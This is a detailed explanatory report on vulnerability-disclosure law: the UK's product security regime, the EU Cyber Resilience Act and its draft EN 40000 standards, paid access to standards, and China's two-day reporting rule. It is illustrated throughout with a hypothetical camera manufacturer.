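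### Why ministers gave up on the voluntary code

The British government began consulting on compulsory rules in May 2019, less than seven months after it published its code of practice. By January 2020 it had decided to legislate. The digital minister, Matt Warman, said in DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT) security consultation* (2020) that more than 90% of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK market lacked a comprehensive disclosure programme.

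That figure came from a review in 2018, the year the code appeared, so it shows how few companies had a programme at the start but not what the code changed. In July 2020, DCMS's *Proposals for regulating consumer smart product cyber security* (2020) acknowledged widespread adoption of the code's guidelines but said that substantive change was "not swift enough" and that poor security was still common. The consumer group Which?, in its response *Call for views*, supported compulsory standards because its tests had repeatedly found serious flaws in popular devices.

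A survey of 6,482 consumers, cited by DCMS, suggests that a voluntary code might have struggled even with more time. Respondents ranked security as the third most important piece of information when buying a connected device. Of those who left it out of their top four, 72% said they expected it to be built in already. If buyers assume that devices are secure, a manufacturer gains few sales by paying staff to read vulnerability reports from the public.

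DCMS had considered making retailers sell only products with a security label. Some respondents objected that a printed label would go out of date, or that it left consumers to protect themselves. Ministers chose a minimum standard for the products instead.

DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the impact assessment for the planned law, estimated a net cost to business of £23.9 million a year and a total net benefit to society of about £6.8 billion, in 2019 prices. In *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023), the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews such assessments, found the evidence in a later update sufficient. Both figures cover the whole package, which also bans default passwords, so they do not measure the value of a reporting contact alone.

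### An Act for the duties, Regulations for the details

The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, which became law on 6 December 2022, requires companies to comply with any "security requirements" that ministers specify. Ministers specified three in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023*. These cover passwords, information on how to report security issues, and the minimum period for security updates, the same subjects as the first three guidelines in the 2018 code.

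Ministers wanted to be able to change the requirements without passing another Act. Both Houses of Parliament must still approve any change of substance.

The Act defines who must comply more clearly than EN 303 645 does. A manufacturer is anyone who markets a product under their own name or trade mark, even if another company designed and built it. If a product has several manufacturers, each must meet the requirements. A product sold to offices is also covered if consumers can buy an identical one.

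The main exemptions are:

- desktop computers, laptops, and tablets that cannot use a mobile network, unless the manufacturer designed them exclusively for children under 14
- medical devices, electric vehicle charge points and officially assured smart meters, which have their own rules
- cars, motorcycles, tractors and similar vehicles in Great Britain, since February 2025
- some products for supply in Northern Ireland, where certain EU product laws still apply.

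DCMS had proposed to include laptops, and 62% of the 53 people and organisations who answered that question agreed. Ministers left laptops out for the time being, according to the UK government's *Government response to the call for views on consumer connected product cyber security legislation* (2021). One reason was that sellers often reconfigure computers for each customer, which makes it harder to tell whether the final product complies.

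### What a manufacturer must publish

The requirement on security reports is in paragraph 2 of Schedule 1 to the Regulations. It does not use the term "vulnerability disclosure policy". The manufacturer must publish:

- at least one point of contact for reporting security issues
- when the person reporting will receive an acknowledgement
- when that person will receive status updates, until the issue is resolved.

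This information must be accessible, clear and transparent, in English, and free of charge. People must be able to see it without requesting it or giving personal information, so a company cannot put its contact address behind a customer login. The condition about personal information covers only reading the published details, and does not expressly stop a company from requiring a name on the report form. US civilian agencies, by contrast, must accept anonymous reports.

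The contact must take reports about both the device and any software used for its intended purposes, such as a camera's phone app or online video service. For smartphones and tablets with a mobile connection, the manufacturer need not cover such software, probably because that could include almost every app.

Schedule 1 sets no maximum for either time, so a manufacturer could promise an acknowledgement within three months and still comply. According to the explanatory notes to the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, the duty continues while customers are using the product, so the manufacturer cannot take the page down once the product has sold.

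It is less clear whether the manufacturer has to reply. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told a Commons committee in November 2025 that manufacturers must "provide status updates about reported issues", according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025). Schedule 1 requires them only to publish when updates will come. A regulator could argue that a company that never keeps to its timetable has not published when people "will receive" an answer, but the Regulations do not settle the point.

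### Deemed compliance through three paragraphs of ISO/IEC 29147

Schedule 2 sets the conditions for deemed compliance. The original 2023 version offered two routes for security reports:

1. The manufacturer complies with provision 5.2-1 of EN 303 645, which requires a published policy with a contact and the same two timelines.
2. The manufacturer complies with paragraphs 6.2.2, 6.2.5 and 6.5 of ISO/IEC 29147, on receiving reports, acknowledging them and continuing to communicate. It must also publish how to reach its reporting mechanism and when people will hear from it, in English, free, without prior request and without asking for personal information.

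The ISO/IEC route saves a manufacturer little work, since it requires publishing almost the same information as Schedule 1. It may even require more, because a company that relies on paragraph 6.2.5 presumably has to acknowledge the reports it receives as well as publish when it will acknowledge them. The route is probably most useful to companies that already follow ISO/IEC 29147 and want to cite it.

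Read literally, the condition about English applies only to the ISO/IEC route, so a manufacturer using the EN 303 645 route might be deemed compliant even if its policy is in another language. This looks like an oversight, because the drafters did attach the condition to the equivalent EN 303 645 route for support periods.

In 2021, the UK government planned to accept all of clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 29147. The final version of Schedule 2 keeps two paragraphs of that clause and adds clause 6.5. It leaves out the standard's clauses on advisories and on the content of a disclosure policy, and it does not mention ISO/IEC 30111. ISO meant vendors to use the two standards together, but a manufacturer can satisfy Schedule 2 without any of the internal process that ISO/IEC 30111 describes.

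### Whether anything compels a fix

Without ISO/IEC 30111, any duty to repair a flaw would have to come from another part of the regime. Several provisions seem at first to impose one.

Schedule 1 refers to status updates "until the resolution" of the reported issue, which implies that the issue will be resolved. But a manufacturer could tell the reporter every month that it was still considering the issue.

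Manufacturers must also publish the minimum period during which they will provide security updates, and they may not shorten it afterwards. Buyers can use this date to compare products. However, manufacturers choose the length of the period, and no provision specifies which flaws the updates must fix or how soon.

The strongest wording is in the Act, which requires a manufacturer told of a possible "compliance failure" to take all reasonable steps to investigate. If there is one, the manufacturer must take all reasonable steps to remedy it as soon as practicable, and notify the regulator. But a compliance failure is a breach of one of the three security requirements, such as a missing contact page, so the term usually doesn't cover a flaw that lets strangers take over a device.

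The regime requires manufacturers to deal with default passwords shared across devices, the main weakness that Mirai exploited, but not with most other vulnerabilities. If a researcher reports that every unit of a camera has the password "admin123", the manufacturer must act because the product breaches Schedule 1.

A member of the House of Lords asked what would happen if an approved product later turned out to contain vulnerabilities, and the minister replied that the regulator could act on a "security risk" (Westminster Brief, *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) (Amendment)*, 2025). This answer was broader than the Act, which lets the regulator order a company to change its conduct only where there is, or is likely to be, a breach of a duty.

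### The camera company under UK law

The camera company in the earlier example repaired its product in 60 days and kept its customer informed. Its position under the UK rules would be as follows:

| What the company did | UK position |
|---|---|
| Published an email address for reports | Required |
| Published an encryption key | Not required |
| Gave no reply or update times on its security page | Breach |
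| Replied to the customer after two days | Not clearly required under Schedule 1 |
| Released a fix on day 60 | Not required |
| Published an advisory | Not required |
| Asked a national CSIRT to coordinate | Not required |
| Left an obsolete model unrepaired | Allowed, at least after any published support period ends |

A company that handled the report well would still break the law because its web page doesn't say when it will acknowledge reports or send updates. It fails EN 303 645 for the same reason. The ISO/IEC route in Schedule 2 would not help, because it also requires these times. The company could comply by adding to the page: "We acknowledge reports within five working days. We then send an update every two weeks until the issue is resolved."

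The flaw would probably not breach the password requirement, because that requirement governs how manufacturers set passwords, and the camera's video address could be opened without one. Although the faulty code was the chip maker's, the company would have no duty under the Act unless it also sold connected products under its own name.

### The Regulations name editions that are out of date or about to be

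The Regulations define EN 303 645 as the version of 19 June 2020 and ISO/IEC 29147 as the second edition of 2018. ETSI has since replaced the 2020 version of EN 303 645 with a 2024 edition, and ISO plans to merge ISO/IEC 29147 into ISO/IEC 30111.

The Regulations cite a fixed edition of each standard for a good constitutional reason. If they referred to whatever text was current, ETSI or ISO could change the conditions for compliance with UK law without Parliament's approval. With a fixed edition, manufacturers also know exactly which text applies.

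The disadvantage is that UK law and ordinary practice increasingly differ. A manufacturer whose laboratory has tested its product against the 2024 edition does not automatically qualify for deemed compliance. It must also check provision 5.2-1 in the 2020 edition. If it relies on that standard, it must give the version and date in its statement of compliance.

For now, the difference is small. But the 2024 revision lets a manufacturer write "quickly" instead of a number of days, and one that did so might struggle to show that it had clearly published when people would hear from it, as Schedule 1 requires. The planned merger is a larger problem for the ISO/IEC route, because the three paragraphs may have no direct equivalent in the new text. Companies could still rely on the 2018 edition if they can obtain a copy after ISO withdraws it.

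Ministers can update the cited editions by making new regulations. DCMS said it put the details in regulations partly to allow alignment with future ETSI standards. Ministers amended the Regulations in February and December 2025 but did not update either edition.

### Japanese and Singaporean labels count from December 2025

An amendment to Schedule 2 took effect on 4 December 2025. A product now meets all three security requirements if it has a valid label at the STAR-1 level of Japan's JC-STAR scheme or at any level of Singapore's labelling scheme. The label also replaces the UK statement of compliance. Both schemes draw on EN 303 645, and Narayan argued that there was "no security advantage" in making manufacturers prove the same things twice.

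The UK made the change as part of agreements with Singapore and Japan that took effect on 1 January 2026. Singapore's label is enough by itself in the UK, but a product that complies with UK law must still go through a simplified application for Singapore's lowest label, according to CSA's *Singapore signs MoU with the United Kingdom on cooperation on mutual recognition* (2025). Japan's economy ministry, METI, announced that the UK and Japan still had to settle how manufacturers would prove they hold Japan's label.

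The commercial effect is probably modest. In 2024 the UK imported about £442 million of potentially affected goods from Japan and £88 million from Singapore, and exported about £183 million to Japan and £84 million to Singapore, according to Westminster Brief. The government had no estimate of how much businesses would save.

Members of the Lords were more concerned about oversight, asking how the government would notice if the foreign schemes became weaker and whether the British regulator could see the evidence behind a label. The minister answered the first question by saying that the amendment covers only specific versions of the two schemes and that the UK can withdraw from the agreements. She did not say whether the regulator would have access to the evidence.

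In this case the government presents a fixed edition as a safeguard. But as before, even a harmless revision by Singapore could leave newly labelled products outside the definition until ministers amend it. Recognising Singapore's labels does not weaken the UK's checks much, because the UK relies on manufacturers' declarations, as Singapore does for its lowest label.

### Importers, retailers and penalties

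A British regulator may find it hard to pursue a small manufacturer abroad that sells through online shops, so the Act also places duties on the companies that bring its products to British customers. Every product must come with a statement of compliance or a summary of it, unless a recognised label replaces them. In the statement, the manufacturer declares that in its opinion it has met Schedule 1 or Schedule 2, and gives the support period. No laboratory or official has to approve the statement. Manufacturers and importers must keep a copy for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer.

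Importers and distributors, including retailers, may not supply a product without this document, or if they know or believe that the product breaches the requirements. An importer that hears of a possible breach must investigate. A distributor need not investigate, but it must contact the manufacturer and notify the regulator once it is, or should be, aware of a manufacturer's breach. If the manufacturer seems unlikely to fix the breach, importers and distributors must take reasonable steps to keep the product off the market.

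In practice, a shop that stocks the camera has to check for a statement of compliance but does not have to test whether anyone answers the manufacturer's security email. A named person at the manufacturer does, however, have to sign the statement.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the regime. It can order a company to comply, to stop selling a product or, in serious cases, to recall it. Ignoring such an order is an offence. Under the Act, OPSS can also impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues. Penalties must be proportionate, so the camera company would be unlikely to face a penalty near the maximum for omitting two timeframes from a web page.

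### The arguments over so small a requirement

DCMS wanted requirements that suited every product in scope, that officials could test, and that did not burden small businesses. A published contact meets all three aims. It is easy to check, and the same wording works for a doorbell and a washing machine. A single repair deadline would be much harder to set, because some flaws take an afternoon to fix and others require new hardware. Some respondents to the 2020 call for views also warned that stricter update duties might lead manufacturers to promise shorter support periods.

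The contact also seemed to be the easiest of the three requirements to introduce. Of the 34 respondents who answered a question about it, 32% expected significant barriers to meeting it on the proposed timetable, compared with 39% for passwords and 46% for support periods. The sample was small and self-selected.

According to the UK government, some respondents asked for a deadline for replying to reports and a role for the regulator in the process. A few wanted disclosure policies to promise that researchers would not be prosecuted. Ministers kept the original requirements, which give a researcher in the UK an address to write to but no new legal protection for having tested the product.

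A respondent to the 2019 consultation feared "a race to the bottom" in which companies met the three compulsory requirements and neglected the rest of the code. DCMS replied that it was taking a staged approach and intended to add requirements later. The two amendments in 2025 exempted vehicles and made compliance easier for holders of foreign labels, but added no requirements. Ministers must publish their first review of the Regulations before 29 April 2029, a few months after ISO's planned publication of the merged standard.

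Few manufacturers had any disclosure programme in 2018, which is a good reason for starting small but a weaker reason for stopping there. Ministers could close the most obvious gap by requiring manufacturers to meet the reply times they publish, without setting any deadlines themselves. The Act already allows ministers to impose duties that continue after a product goes on sale.

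## 2022 to 2026: The EU makes vulnerability handling a condition of sale

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will let manufacturers sell a connected product in the European Union only if they have a process for handling its vulnerabilities. The UK's rules for consumer devices require little more than a published contact and two timeframes. The EU act also requires manufacturers to fix flaws, supply updates and tell the public about them, and it covers business software as well as consumer devices such as home cameras.

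### NIS2 names the standards and appoints coordinators

An earlier EU law, the NIS2 Directive of December 2022, requires organisations that provide important services, such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers, to manage risks to their computer systems, including through vulnerability handling and disclosure. One of the directive's recitals names ISO/IEC 30111 and 29147 as sources of guidance. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but impose no duties, so this reference has about as much force as the FDA's mention of the same standards in 2016.

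NIS2 did more to change the coordinator's role by requiring each member state to designate one of its CSIRTs as a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. *Deep dive session* (D'Amato, 2025), a set of workshop slides, quotes the recital that describes this team as a trusted intermediary between the person reporting a flaw and the manufacturer. The team can find the right contact at a company, help negotiate a publication date and deal with flaws that affect several companies. People can also report flaws through it anonymously. Nobody has to use the coordinator, but someone who finds a flaw in any EU country should now have an official body to turn to when a company doesn't answer.

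The directive placed duties on a hospital with insecure cameras on its network, but not on the cameras' manufacturer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act, was partly intended to close that gap.

### Which products the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. These include laptops, which the UK left out, as well as operating systems, industrial controllers and separately sold components. Medical devices, cars and aircraft equipment are exempt because they have their own rules.

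A manufacturer's online service counts as part of the product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a cloud service that stores a connected camera's recordings. A website that only advertises the camera is outside the Act.

The handling duties do not apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. The separate duty to report exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities still covers these older products.

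Member states may not add their own security requirements for the sale of products that the Act covers. Under the Act's recitals, however, any public or private body may set stricter conditions for what it buys, and member states should consider vulnerability handling in their own purchases. A European city could require a 30-day repair deadline in its contract for traffic cameras, even though no manufacturer has to offer one to the general public.

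### CE marking, support periods and fines

Article 6, quoted in *Deep Dive Session Security Controls* (D'Amato, 2026), sets two conditions for sale. The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, and the manufacturer's processes must meet the requirements in Part II. A manufacturer with no way of handling vulnerability reports therefore may not sell a camera, even if the camera meets the Part I requirements.

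The manufacturer declares that it meets both conditions by putting the CE marking on the product, as makers of toys and electrical goods already do. It must first assess the product and its own processes, and prepare a technical file. The file includes the disclosure policy, evidence that the company has provided a contact address, and a description of how it distributes updates securely. The manufacturer keeps the file for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer.

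Who carries out the assessment depends on the product. The annexes, which cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII* reproduces, list the products that need stricter treatment:

- For most products, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself.
- For "important" products in Class I, such as routers, password managers and security cameras, it can do so only if it applies harmonised standards or one of a few recognised substitutes. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the work.
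- For "important" products in Class II, such as firewalls, an outside assessment is the rule.
- For "critical" products, such as smartcards, the Commission can make a European cybersecurity certificate compulsory.

The handling duties last for the support period, which must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Neither the ISO/IEC standards nor the UK rules set a minimum. The manufacturer must record how it determined the period and tell buyers when it ends. It must also keep each security update available for at least ten years after issuing it, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

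Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Authorities can also order a manufacturer to withdraw or recall a product, which could cost a camera maker more than a fine.

### The eight handling duties

Part II of Annex I lists what manufacturers must do about vulnerabilities:

1. They must identify and document the product's vulnerabilities and components, and draw up a software bill of materials in a machine-readable format. The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the manufacturer built in directly. The manufacturer need not publish it, but an authority can ask to see it.
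2. They must address and remediate vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risks. Where technically feasible, they must supply security updates separately from new features, so that users don't have to accept a redesigned app to get a repair.
3. They must test and review the product's security regularly. A company cannot simply wait for outsiders to report flaws.
4. Once a security update is available, they must publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes. This includes a description, the affected products, the impact, the severity and what users should do. In justified cases, manufacturers may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update.
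5. They must put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure.
6. They must make it easier for people to share information about potential vulnerabilities, including those in other companies' components. At a minimum they must provide a contact address. According to a recital, this contact should not rely only on automated tools such as chatbots.
7. They must have a secure way to distribute updates, and the updates must be automatic where that is applicable.
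8. They must distribute available security updates without delay and free of charge, with advisory messages. Only a business customer that orders a custom-made product can agree to pay.

Annex I does not mention either ISO/IEC standard, but much of it will be familiar to a company that follows them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found in a comparison of existing standards that ISO/IEC 30111 was the most relevant to these duties and covered five of the eight, with ISO/IEC 29147 also relevant. The overlap is as follows:

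| Duty | What the ISO/IEC standards already had | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify and document | Tracking and verification of reports | Software bill of materials |
| 2. Fix | Steps for developing and testing a repair, on the vendor's own schedule | A duty to fix, without delay, and separate security updates |
| 3. Test regularly | Tests of each repair; in-house testing as one source of reports | Regular tests of the whole product |
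| 4. Publish fixed flaws | Advisories, which a vendor could send to customers only | Compulsory publication |
| 5. Disclosure policy | A policy with a contact mechanism | A duty to enforce the policy |
| 6. Contact for reports | Contact mechanism required | Legal force, but little new content |
| 7. Secure distribution | Advice that users should be able to verify a patch | A secure mechanism, automatic where applicable |
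| 8. Supply updates | Release of the fix with an advisory | Updates free of charge |

The second duty makes the most difference to users. Under the ISO/IEC standards, a vendor could confirm a flaw and decide not to fix it, and under the UK rules a manufacturer usually still can. The Act requires the manufacturer to deal with the flaw. However, the duty is to "address and remediate" in relation to risk, which probably allows a temporary protection, or a low priority if the danger is slight.

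The Act requires companies to act "without delay" but sets no number of days, unlike the FDA's 60-day condition for reporting relief. The time allowed can therefore vary with the flaw, but a company cannot be sure in advance what will count as fast enough. The acceptable time may also get shorter. According to the European Commission's *Minutes 5th Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026), officials at a June 2026 meeting said that AI models able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities had raised concern about how quickly attackers can now work.

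The Act is less specific than the UK Regulations about what a disclosure policy must contain. A recital describes a structured process that lets the manufacturer diagnose and repair a flaw before the details become public. But Annex I does not require the policy to state when a finder will receive a reply, or to promise that the manufacturer won't sue. A harmonised standard could specify these details.

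### The camera company under EU law

If the camera company from the earlier example put its three current models on the EU market after the Act applies in full, its email address would meet the sixth duty, but its security page might not meet the fifth. A contact address and an encryption key are not a policy on how the company and the finder will coordinate.

The company told the chip maker about the faulty video software because that was sensible. Article 13 would require this. If the company had written its own fix for the chip maker's software, it would also have to share the code or documentation for that fix with the chip maker, where appropriate.

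Its 60-day repair is harder to judge. The risk was high because strangers could watch people in their homes, but the company depended on the chip maker for corrected code and switched off remote viewing while it waited. An authority would probably accept the 60 days if the company had kept records of each step. It would be much less likely to accept the 300 days that the ISO/IEC standards allowed.

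New cameras would be a different problem, because Part I of Annex I bars manufacturers from placing a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. This applies to each camera, not just to the model. Engineers had reproduced the flaw by day ten, so the company would probably be in breach if it kept shipping unpatched cameras from its factory until day 60, unless switching off remote viewing had made the flaw impractical to exploit. Neither ISO/IEC standard has such a rule.

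The Act would also make the advisory compulsory, but it requires only about five of the sixteen elements the company included. The company would not have to credit the customer, for example. It would also have to supply version 4.2 free of charge, and the later correction too if that counted as a security update.

The company had stopped selling the fourth model years before. If the company last sold it before December 2027, the Act would not require a repair. If the company sold it later and the support period was still running, the company could no longer close that part of the case by calling the product obsolete. With a software bill of materials, the company would have known on the first day that all four models and its video doorbell contained code from the same chip maker.

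### Silent patching

Manufacturers sometimes fix a flaw in an ordinary update without disclosing the flaw, a practice called silent patching. They have a serious reason for it, because attackers can study a security notice and then target users who haven't updated. But users who see only "performance improvements" have little reason to install the update quickly, and a company that runs many devices cannot tell which updates are urgent.

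Some scholars have argued that silent patching falls outside the Act. They are right as far as reporting to the authorities goes. If a company's own engineers find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it, the company does not have to notify a CSIRT and ENISA, and it has no outside finder to coordinate with.

However, this claim is hard to reconcile with the fourth handling duty if it is meant to cover the whole Act. Manufacturers must publish information about fixed vulnerabilities once a security update is available, and the text makes no exception for flaws they found themselves. They may delay publication only in "duly justified cases", and only until users have had a chance to apply the patch. This exception would be unnecessary if manufacturers could already lawfully stay silent forever. The eighth duty also supports this reading, because it requires security updates to come with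 advisory messages.

A manufacturer could still stay silent by classifying the problem as an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability, and an outsider might struggle to prove otherwise. It is also unclear whether a company must publish when it repairs only its own servers, because the duty begins when a security update has been "made available", and nobody has to install anything after a server repair. ISO/IEC 30111 lets a vendor simply document such a repair.

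Enforcement will depend partly on researchers, who can compare two versions of a program to see what changed. If they find an undisclosed security fix, they could report it to the authorities. Silently patching products that customers already have is therefore best described as a breach that may be hard to detect.

### A lighter regime for open-source stewards

Much commercial software contains open-source components, which anyone may use and change. Their developers are often volunteers who could not realistically run regular security tests or guarantee five years of updates. If the Act had treated them all as manufacturers, some might have stopped publishing their work.

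The Act avoids this mainly by covering only commercial supply. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties. A project can accept donations without becoming commercial, as long as it does not intend to make a profit. A company that charges for its own open-source product has the same duties as any other manufacturer.

Open-source software stewards fall between these two cases. They are organisations, such as certain foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use and help keep it viable. A steward might host the code of a video library that many camera makers use, or steer its development.

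Under Article 24, a steward must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective vulnerability handling. The policy must cover documenting and fixing flaws and promote sharing information about them. Stewards must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities and have some reporting duties. They do not have to meet the eight duties in Annex I, may not put the CE marking on the software, and cannot be fined under the Act.

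This leaves most of the responsibility with the company that makes money from the component. If the camera maker uses the free video library, it must handle the library's flaws as part of its own product, report them to the library's maintainers, and share any fix it has developed. Tested patches save maintainers work, but large numbers of automated reports could add to it.

### From the Commission's request to EN 40000-1-3

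On 3 February 2025 the European Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to write 41 harmonised standards for the Act (*Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). Some are "horizontal" standards for all products, and others are "vertical" standards for one type of product, such as browsers or home security devices.

The Commission's request allowed the standards bodies to use international standards if they suited the Act. But neither ISO/IEC 29147 nor 30111 required a software bill of materials or free updates, and many of their provisions were only recommendations. A manufacturer could follow both standards and still skip a step the Act required, so an authority could not reasonably presume that a manufacturer that followed them had met its legal duties.

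The committee therefore wrote a new standard on top of the old ones. The horizontal series, EN 40000, has four parts so far:

- EN 40000-1-1 defines the vocabulary.
- EN 40000-1-2 sets out principles for managing security risks over a product's life.
- EN 40000-1-3 covers vulnerability handling.
- EN 40000-1-4 will be a catalogue of technical security controls.

D'Amato, who is the committee's rapporteur for part 1-3, explained in 2025 that its structure would follow the disclosure and handling process in the two ISO/IEC standards. The contents list of the December 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), runs through the same six phases as ISO/IEC 30111. The table below combines that list with the sources in D'Amato's slides, which describe a slightly earlier draft:

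| Phase | Main requirements in the draft | ISO/IEC clauses named as sources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Internal handling policy, disclosure policy, secure communication, lists of software and hardware components | 29147, clauses 9 and 5.8.2; none for the component lists |
| Receipt | Channel for reports, monitoring, regular tests and reviews | 29147, clauses 6.2.2 and 6.2.3; 30111, clause 7.1.3; none for regular tests |
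| Verification | Initial assessment, then a risk assessment | 30111, clause 7.1.4 |
| Remediation | Deciding on a repair, developing it and testing it | 30111, clause 7.1.5 |
| Release | Security update and release information | 30111, clause 7.1.6; 29147, clauses 7.4 to 7.7 |
| Post-release | Follow-up after the update | 30111, clause 7.1.7 |

British law also influenced the work. D'Amato's slides cite the UK Regulations as an example of current practice for the reporting channel and contact details, alongside ISO/IEC 29147 and the ETSI standard for consumer devices.

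The slides give an expected output and an assessment method for each requirement. For the disclosure policy, an assessor looks for the policy and for "evidence that the process is followed", which gives some meaning to the Act's word "enforce". A company that ignored every report could still pass the ETSI test for consumer devices but should fail an assessment that requires evidence of how it handled real reports.

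The draft also turns several of the ISO/IEC standards' recommendations and options into requirements. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for dealing with vulnerabilities*, a summary by a company that sells compliance software, gives these examples:

- The public policy must include a promise not to take legal action against people who report to the manufacturer first, don't exploit the flaw and don't attempt blackmail. ISO/IEC 29147 leaves legal terms optional.
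- The manufacturer must confirm receipt within a fixed time, which IBF Solutions puts at 48 to 72 hours in most cases. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 29147 had recommended seven days.
- If the final repair will take a while, the manufacturer must offer an interim workaround.
- It must keep a list of hardware parts as well as software components.

The hardware list goes beyond the Act's wording, which requires manufacturers to document components but requires a formal bill of materials only for software. In July 2025 the committee was still asking whether to require an explicit hardware list. A manufacturer that objects to this or any other requirement could omit it, but would lose the presumption of conformity for the corresponding duties.

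### No presumption of conformity yet

The first two parts of EN 40000 came out on 18 November 2026. Part 1-3 was still a draft two days earlier, according to IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*. Its progress was slower than planned:

- The original deadline for adopting it was 30 August 2026.
- National bodies finished commenting on 5 March 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025). In June the Commission hoped that the committee would deal with the comments swiftly, and stressed the standard's strategic importance.
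- In July the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) proposed moving the deadline to 30 October.
- On 10 November the Commission extended the deadlines for certain horizontal standards and all product-specific ones by three months in total. If part 1-3 was among them, its new deadline was 30 November.

The presumption also requires the Commission to cite a published standard in the *Official Journal*, and by mid-November 2026 it had cited no part of EN 40000. IBF Solutions reported that part 1-3 was the only horizontal part expected to be cited, and that there were no plans to cite part 1-2. The reason may be that, as D'Amato describes them, part 1-2 sets goals and minimum outcomes for a company's processes, while part 1-3 adds the assessment criteria that an authority needs before it can presume conformity.

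A manufacturer that buys and follows EN 40000-1-2 today will therefore probably become more secure, but it will gain no legal advantage. The same applies to the 17 draft product standards that ETSI released for comment in summer 2026. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) describes them as only candidates for the presumption of conformity.

The delay is inconvenient but not critical for most manufacturers. They can assess themselves without a harmonised standard, though they will have more to explain if an authority asks questions. The delay matters more to the camera company because security cameras are in Class I, where self-assessment is an additional benefit of harmonised standards, according to slides by the European Commission (2025).

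To avoid an outside assessment altogether, the company would need a cited standard for the camera itself and another for its vulnerability handling. For the camera, ETSI is preparing EN 304 632, which covers smart home security products and, after the latest extension, is due around the end of January 2027. Part 1-3 would cover vulnerability handling.

If either standard is missing when the company has to assess its camera, a notified body will have to examine the requirements that standard would have covered. For vulnerability handling, it would review the company's documents and supporting evidence, and could refuse a certificate if the process was inadequate. Member states were supposed to have enough notified bodies by the end of 2026, but participants at the Commission's June meeting expected competition for their services.

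A harmonised standard is less voluntary in practice than in law. No law obliges the camera company to follow EN 40000-1-3, but most companies in its position will probably do so if the alternative is to pay an outside body and wait for an appointment.

### Paying to read the rules

Standards bodies usually charge for their texts. The current edition of ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) is 13 pages long and costs €130 before tax at one online shop. Even a draft can be expensive. DIN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026), the German edition of draft EN 40000-1-3, costs at least €124.80, although it was published for people to comment on before 7 October 2026.

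Critics object that people should be able to read the rules that govern them without paying. The fee for one standard is trivial for a large manufacturer, but a small manufacturer may have to buy several, including those that the first one cites. Researchers and consumer groups also need access to check whether a company does what it claims. A finder who believes a manufacturer has broken its disclosure policy would have to buy the standard to learn what the policy should have contained.

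Standards bodies reply that sales help fund their work, and that nobody has to use a standard because the law itself is free to read. The second argument is weak for Class I products, because a manufacturer that doesn't use the standard needs an outside assessment.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The organisations sued, and a lower court agreed with the Commission. On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified their disclosure.

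The ruling concerned requests for documents that the Commission holds. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order CEN to publish its catalogue for free. In its 2025 request, the Commission noted that people may use the EU's rules on public documents to seek access to the harmonised standards written for the Cyber Resilience Act.

A small camera maker should therefore be able to request EN 40000-1-3 once it is finished, instead of buying it. However, D'Amato's slides define several requirements by citing clauses of ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111. If the final text keeps these references, the maker will need those standards too. The Court did not decide whether its reasoning extends to international standards that a harmonised standard cites.

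## 2021 to 2026: Reporting exploited vulnerabilities to governments becomes compulsory

Neither ISO/IEC standard requires a vendor to tell a government about a vulnerability. China has required this since September 2021 and the EU since September 2026, even if no fix exists yet. China's rule covers any vulnerability a company learns of in its products, while the EU's covers only those that attackers are already using. The EU also requires companies to report severe security incidents.

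### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry issued its rules on product vulnerabilities in July 2021, together with the Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator. Much of the text resembles ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111. Companies must keep a channel open for reports, verify and repair flaws promptly, and tell users how to protect themselves.

Under Article 7, as translated in Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), a company must send information about a flaw to the industry ministry within two days, a duty that the standards lack. The company must name the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and scope. The duty still applied in 2026, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

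Few companies can write and test a patch in two days, so the ministry will usually have the details while users are still exposed. The camera company in the earlier example took 60 days to release a fix.

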